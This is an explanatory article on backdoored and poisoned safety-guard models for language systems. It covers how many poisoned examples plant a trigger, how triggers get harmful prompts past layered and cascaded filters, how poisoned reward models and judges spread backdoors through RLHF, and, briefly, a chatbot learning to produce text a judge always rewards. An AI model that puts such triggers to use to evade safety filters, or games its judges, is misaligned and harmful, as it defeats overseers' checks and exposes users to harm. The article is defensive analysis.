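The developer can also discard the guard and train a new one from the base model on data that someone has checked. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data and the check removes it, the new guard has no backdoor. A developer who repairs the old guard without knowing the trigger can't tell whether the repair has worked. The researchers who measured 0% after merging could test their repair because they knew the trigger.

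Retraining models of this size takes little time. Tong and colleagues trained each 7-billion-parameter judge on 100,000 examples in about five hours, using four graphics processors. Checking the data takes much longer. At one minute per example, a reviewer would need about 230 hours to check the original Llama Guard dataset and almost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to check Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million examples.

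The check also has to be thorough. Suppose 250 of the 100,000 examples in a dataset are poisoned. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results gives a rough idea of what happens if the check misses some.

| Poisoned examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 66% |
| 96% | 10 | 7% |
| 98% | 5 | 0.4% |

The curve comes from chat models, so the exact figures may be wrong for a guard model. But a check that catches nine in ten poisoned examples could plausibly still leave a working backdoor.

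A developer who can't check all the training data could train a new guard on a smaller set that people have fully verified. The first Llama Guard was trained on only about 14,000 examples, so a usable guard doesn't need millions. The new guard would probably miss more of the unusual attacks and cover fewer languages than one trained on the full dataset. To recover some of that coverage, the developer could merge it with the suspect guard, provided both came from the same base model. The new guard would be free of poisoned fine-tuning data, as the dilution argument requires, and the developer could give it more weight in the merge. This would be worth testing because the developer wouldn't need to know the trigger or review all the old data.

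Retraining doesn't help if the backdoor is in the base model, because the new guard inherits it. An operator who downloaded a finished guard without its training data can't retrain it. That operator can try to repair the weights, ask the developer for a new version or switch to a guard built on a different base model.

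## How far can a system rely on a filter that might be poisoned?

A system can tolerate one poisoned filter if another layer can block the request on its own and doesn't have the same backdoor. The backdoor does much more damage when the other layers depend on the poisoned filter or were trained on the same poisoned data.

### After the filter says "safe"

A harmful prompt that passes the input filter still has to get past the main model and any output filter. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

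P(harmful answer) = P(input filter misses) × P(main model complies) × P(output filter misses)

where each later probability covers only the requests that got past the earlier layers. Suppose the main model complies with 10% of plainly harmful requests and there is no output filter. With an input filter that misses 5% of them, 0.5% lead to a harmful answer. With a backdoored filter that misses 83%, the figure is 8.3%.

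The main model offers much less protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a jailbreak success rate of 86% against a model with no filter and 4.4% against one with the company's first-generation classifiers. If a trigger got 83% of such jailbreaks past the filter, about 71% of all attempts would succeed. This estimate is pessimistic because the backdoors in *Rapid Poison* usually worked less well on jailbreaks than on plain requests.

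A trigger can also get the attacker a better answer, because disguising text to get past a filter can make the main model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, with the questions and answers disguised in ways that attackers use to get past filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. An attacker with a working trigger wouldn't need a disguise to pass the filter, but would still have to persuade the main model to answer.

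### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose a system has two filters and blocks a prompt if either one labels it unsafe. A harmful prompt gets through only if both miss it. If each filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Real filters may fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that see the same input:

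P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the misses are independent. The table applies the formula to filters that miss 5% of harmful prompts when clean and 83% of triggered harmful prompts when backdoored.

| State of the filters | Correlation of misses | Harmful prompts that both miss |
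|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0 | 0.25% |
| Both clean | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Both clean | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| One backdoored | 0 | 4.2% |
| Both backdoored, same trigger | 0 | 69% |
| Both backdoored, same trigger | 1 | 83% |

A pair of filters never misses more prompts than the better one would alone, so when only one has a backdoor, the pair misses at most 5% of triggered prompts, however strongly the misses correlate. The operator loses the benefit of a second filter but keeps the protection of the clean one.

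A miss rate of 5% is optimistic, though. The Llama Guard model in Tong and colleagues' experiment missed 45% before they poisoned it. Two unrelated filters with that miss rate would together miss 20%, and poisoning one would raise this to 37%.

The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They measured how often LLM judges made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. Among ten judges built from five open models, the average correlation was 0.21. To show how much independent evidence this leaves, they calculated

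effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is about 3.5 for the ten judges. The correlation was 0.56 for three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Guard models do a different job, so these figures only suggest how far from independent two guards might be.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards layered around an older chat model. Under one kind of attack, the guard model alone cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five had no measurable effect on their own. Under a second kind of attack, 19% of attempts got past the guard. A backdoor in the guard would disable the only strong layer in a system that still appeared to have seven.

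More layers also block more harmless text. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% the researchers had predicted from testing each safeguard separately. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower, but an operator can't keep adding filters without making the product worse.

### When one filter decides what the next one sees

Some systems require two filters to agree before they block anything. In the newer Anthropic system, a cheap first stage screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. A harmful conversation gets through if either stage misses it:

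P(miss) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If each stage misses 5% of harmful conversations, the system misses 9.75%. If either stage has a backdoor and misses 83%, the system misses about 84%, because the clean stage either never receives the conversation or can't block it by itself.

Developers can reduce ordinary misses by making the first stage oversensitive. Cunningham and colleagues tested one version that flagged about 10% of traffic, including the vast majority of known attacks. Oversensitivity may not help against a backdoor, though. In the toy classifier described earlier, a triggered harmful prompt gets the same 2% probability of "unsafe" as an ordinary harmless one, so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag nearly every prompt.

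There is no sign that anyone has poisoned Anthropic's classifiers, and testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against its final system. But that result doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the testers were looking for jailbreaks and wouldn't have known its trigger.

An operator could make a cascade safer by also sending the second stage a random 1% of the conversations that the first stage passes. Someone who used a trigger in 500 conversations would have a 99% chance of having at least one checked, though someone who used it in ten would have only a 10% chance. If the first stage normally flags 10% of traffic, the extra checks would add about 9% to the second stage's work.

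A filter's exposure to backdoor triggers also depends on what it reads. Anthropic replaced separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and this more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities. However, the combined classifier also sees any trigger in the prompt. A filter that reads only the answer would see the trigger only if the main model repeated it, so it could be a useful extra layer against backdoors.

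### What "independent" has to mean

An operator can test two filters on the same harmful prompts to see whether they make the same ordinary mistakes. That test won't show whether the filters share a backdoor, because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The operator has to judge the chance of a shared backdoor from how the developers made the filters.

The two filters should be trained on different data, since one poisoned public dataset could plant the same trigger in both. Their labels should also come from different sources, because two developers could collect separate prompts and still use the same labelling model or annotation firm. Using different base models protects against a backdoor that was in a base model before either developer began training, and using different suppliers makes it harder for one insider to reach both filters.

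Many plausible pairs fail at least one of these tests. Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard both have versions built on Llama 3.1. A small classifier may have a different base model from Llama Guard 3 but be trained on its verdicts. Anthropic built both the main model and the two classifier stages in its system, which gives it close control over the training data but might also let one insider tamper with several layers.

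Buying filters from two companies doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. Evidence on how much the supplier matters is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors than other models do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that the supplier made almost no difference for leading models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models.

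Models' accuracy may affect how many mistakes they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, and combining the two in a cascade helped little. The least similar judges that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested were a leading model and a small open one, with a correlation of only 0.07.

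Two filters may make the same mistakes because the same prompts are hard for both to classify, so shared mistakes don't prove a shared backdoor. Filters that make very different mistakes on ordinary prompts could still have the same backdoor if their developers trained them on the same 250 poisoned examples.

### When a poisoned judge trains or grades other models

A guard model's verdicts can affect more than the prompts it screens. Al Masoud and colleagues note that developers use LLM judges to run benchmarks, filter data and provide feedback for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high scores.

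*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a data filter in which several language models vote on each example intended for a new guard. The developers discard an example if the majority confidently disagrees with its label. If most of the models had the same backdoor, the filter would keep triggered harmful prompts falsely labelled "safe" and discard those correctly labelled "unsafe", which could have taught the new guard to ignore the trigger.

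Even ordinary filtering mistakes can affect a model trained on the filtered data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) used LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, to control how much unsafe material went into the training data of image generators. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, about 26% of the generator's outputs were too. That share was 20% when 1.21% of the training images were unsafe, and still 16% when LlavaGuard had removed everything it flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.5% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, but two other judges flagged only 1% and 2% of them, so many of Llama Guard 3's flags may have been false alarms.

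A poisoned judge that grades safety tests can make a dangerous model look safe. The grade on an ordinary test wouldn't change much, because the test wouldn't contain the trigger. But a dishonest developer could train a chatbot to put the trigger in its answers, as Tong and colleagues did with their quality judge, and a backdoored safety judge would then pass harmful answers. An honest developer could run into the same problem if the chatbot learned, through reinforcement learning, to produce text that the judge always rewards.

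Using different judges for training and grading makes such mistakes easier to find. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba's team used Qwen3Guard in reinforcement learning to make a chat model safer, but deliberately graded the model with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model instead. WildGuard is the more independent of these two graders, because Qwen models also helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

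### Experiments with poisoned rewards

The best evidence on how far a backdoor in a judge model spreads comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the main model's answers to prompts during training.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The experiments used Anthropic's public harmlessness data and reward models built on Llama 2. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer above the more harmful one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

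| Poisoned share of data | Poisoned examples (approximate) | Correct without trigger | Correct with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer slightly more than half the time, without lowering its accuracy on clean prompts. A larger model with 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

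Getting the backdoor into the chat model was much harder. It appeared only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned. That threshold fell to 3% when the researchers ran reinforcement learning twice over the data or limited the attack to one harmful topic. The attacker can't write the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning, so the model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reinforce it, and only a few of its training prompts contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF also resists poisoning because it has to work with annotators who often disagree.

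When the backdoor did work, it also worked on harmful topics that the model hadn't seen in training. Chat models trained on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning didn't generalise this way. So reinforcement learning made the attack harder to carry out but more powerful when it succeeded.

These results assume that nobody checks the annotators' labels and that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts when training the chat model. Both assumptions favour the attacker. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger would rarely appear in them, and the backdoored reward model would be unlikely to pass the backdoor on to the chat model. The backdoor could still spread if its trigger occurs naturally in prompts, as a common topic does.

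Later work has found easier ways to backdoor the main model. *SAFER* (2025) cites a result in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on annotators' choices without a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times that share, which fits their explanation that the extra reward-model stage gives some protection. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a benchmark, PoisonBench, in which models often responded to variations of a trigger that were absent from their training data.

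In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to teach models a negative attitude towards AI. The models learned it and still improved on the task's benchmark, so a developer watching that score would have seen nothing wrong.

Even a clean judge doesn't fully protect the main model. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by adding about 200 poisoned prompts to the data used for reinforcement learning in maths, science and coding. They didn't change the program that checked the answers. With the trigger, attacks succeeded 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data.

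Image generators face a similar risk. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) demonstrates a reward-poisoning attack on them. It also surveyed 14 popular models and found that all those with a technical report published since August 2025 had used RLHF.

### Ordinary misses or planted ones?

Guard models make many mistakes even without an attacker. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that rewriting answers in a different style raised a safety judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points, although Llama Guard 3's rate barely changed.

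New kinds of prompt can cause even larger drops. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but its score fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the test. The new set is small, and results for the same guards vary widely between tests. The Llama Guard models caught at most 22% of Young's harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 96% of the harmful answers in Eiras and colleagues' test before the answers were restyled.

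Ordinary misses almost certainly let through more harmful prompts than a backdoor would. A guard that receives a million harmful prompts a year and misses 5% of them lets 50,000 through. If a small group sent 1,000 prompts with a secret trigger, a backdoored guard would let 830 through, compared with 50 without the backdoor. No case of a poisoned guard has been confirmed, and an operator with limited money would do more good by fixing the mistakes it knows about.

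Backdoors are worrying because they help attackers and are hard to notice. If a guard misses 5% of harmful prompts and each attempt has the same chance, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get one through. The 19 failed attempts would each raise an alarm, and the operator could suspend the account. With a trigger that works 83% of the time, the attacker would raise about one alarm for every five successes. The operator would have little to investigate, and the same trigger might work at every company that used the guard.

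Developers can also turn each ordinary weakness that testers find into a training example for the next version. A backdoor can survive many rounds of this retraining if none of the examples contains the trigger.

Whether an operator should first reduce ordinary misses or guard against backdoors depends on what the filter is for. A filter for insults on a customer-service chatbot mainly needs a low miss rate over thousands of messages. A filter meant to stop help with biological weapons has to resist a few determined people, and one reliable, undetected way past it could matter more than thousands of harmless-looking misses. A second filter with separate training data would help with both problems, so an operator can add one without first deciding which matters more.

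### Guidance, law and disclosure

Guidance on poisoning mostly addresses machine-learning models in general, which includes guard models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats backdoor poisoning as a distinct class of attack in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which also covers poisoned data and models from outside suppliers. The taxonomy describes possible defences, but following it is voluntary.

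OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers to track where their data came from, vet data suppliers and compare a model's outputs with trusted sources. Tracking the data would help a guard's developer more against a backdoor than comparing outputs, unless the inputs used for the comparison happened to include the trigger.

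Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against data poisoning and against tampering with the pre-trained components used to build them. It doesn't mention guard models, but a guard inside a high-risk system, such as a system that assesses job applicants, would presumably count as part of that system. The guard on an ordinary shopping chatbot generally wouldn't be covered. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure, but it's unclear whether this includes a separate guard.

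Some developers disclose more than others about their guards' training data. Of the guards described earlier, Qwen3Guard has one of the fuller accounts, while Meta doesn't even give the number of training examples for Llama Guard 4. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) lists WildGuard's training data as ordinary and adversarial synthetic examples, plus real conversations between users and chatbots. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes synthetic training data generated from written rules, along with large pools of harmless text.

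These descriptions help an operator understand what a guard has learned to detect, but they rarely identify everyone who supplied text or labels. An operator choosing two guards can usually check whether they have the same base model, but would probably have to ask both developers whether the guards also share a dataset, a labelling model or an annotation firm.
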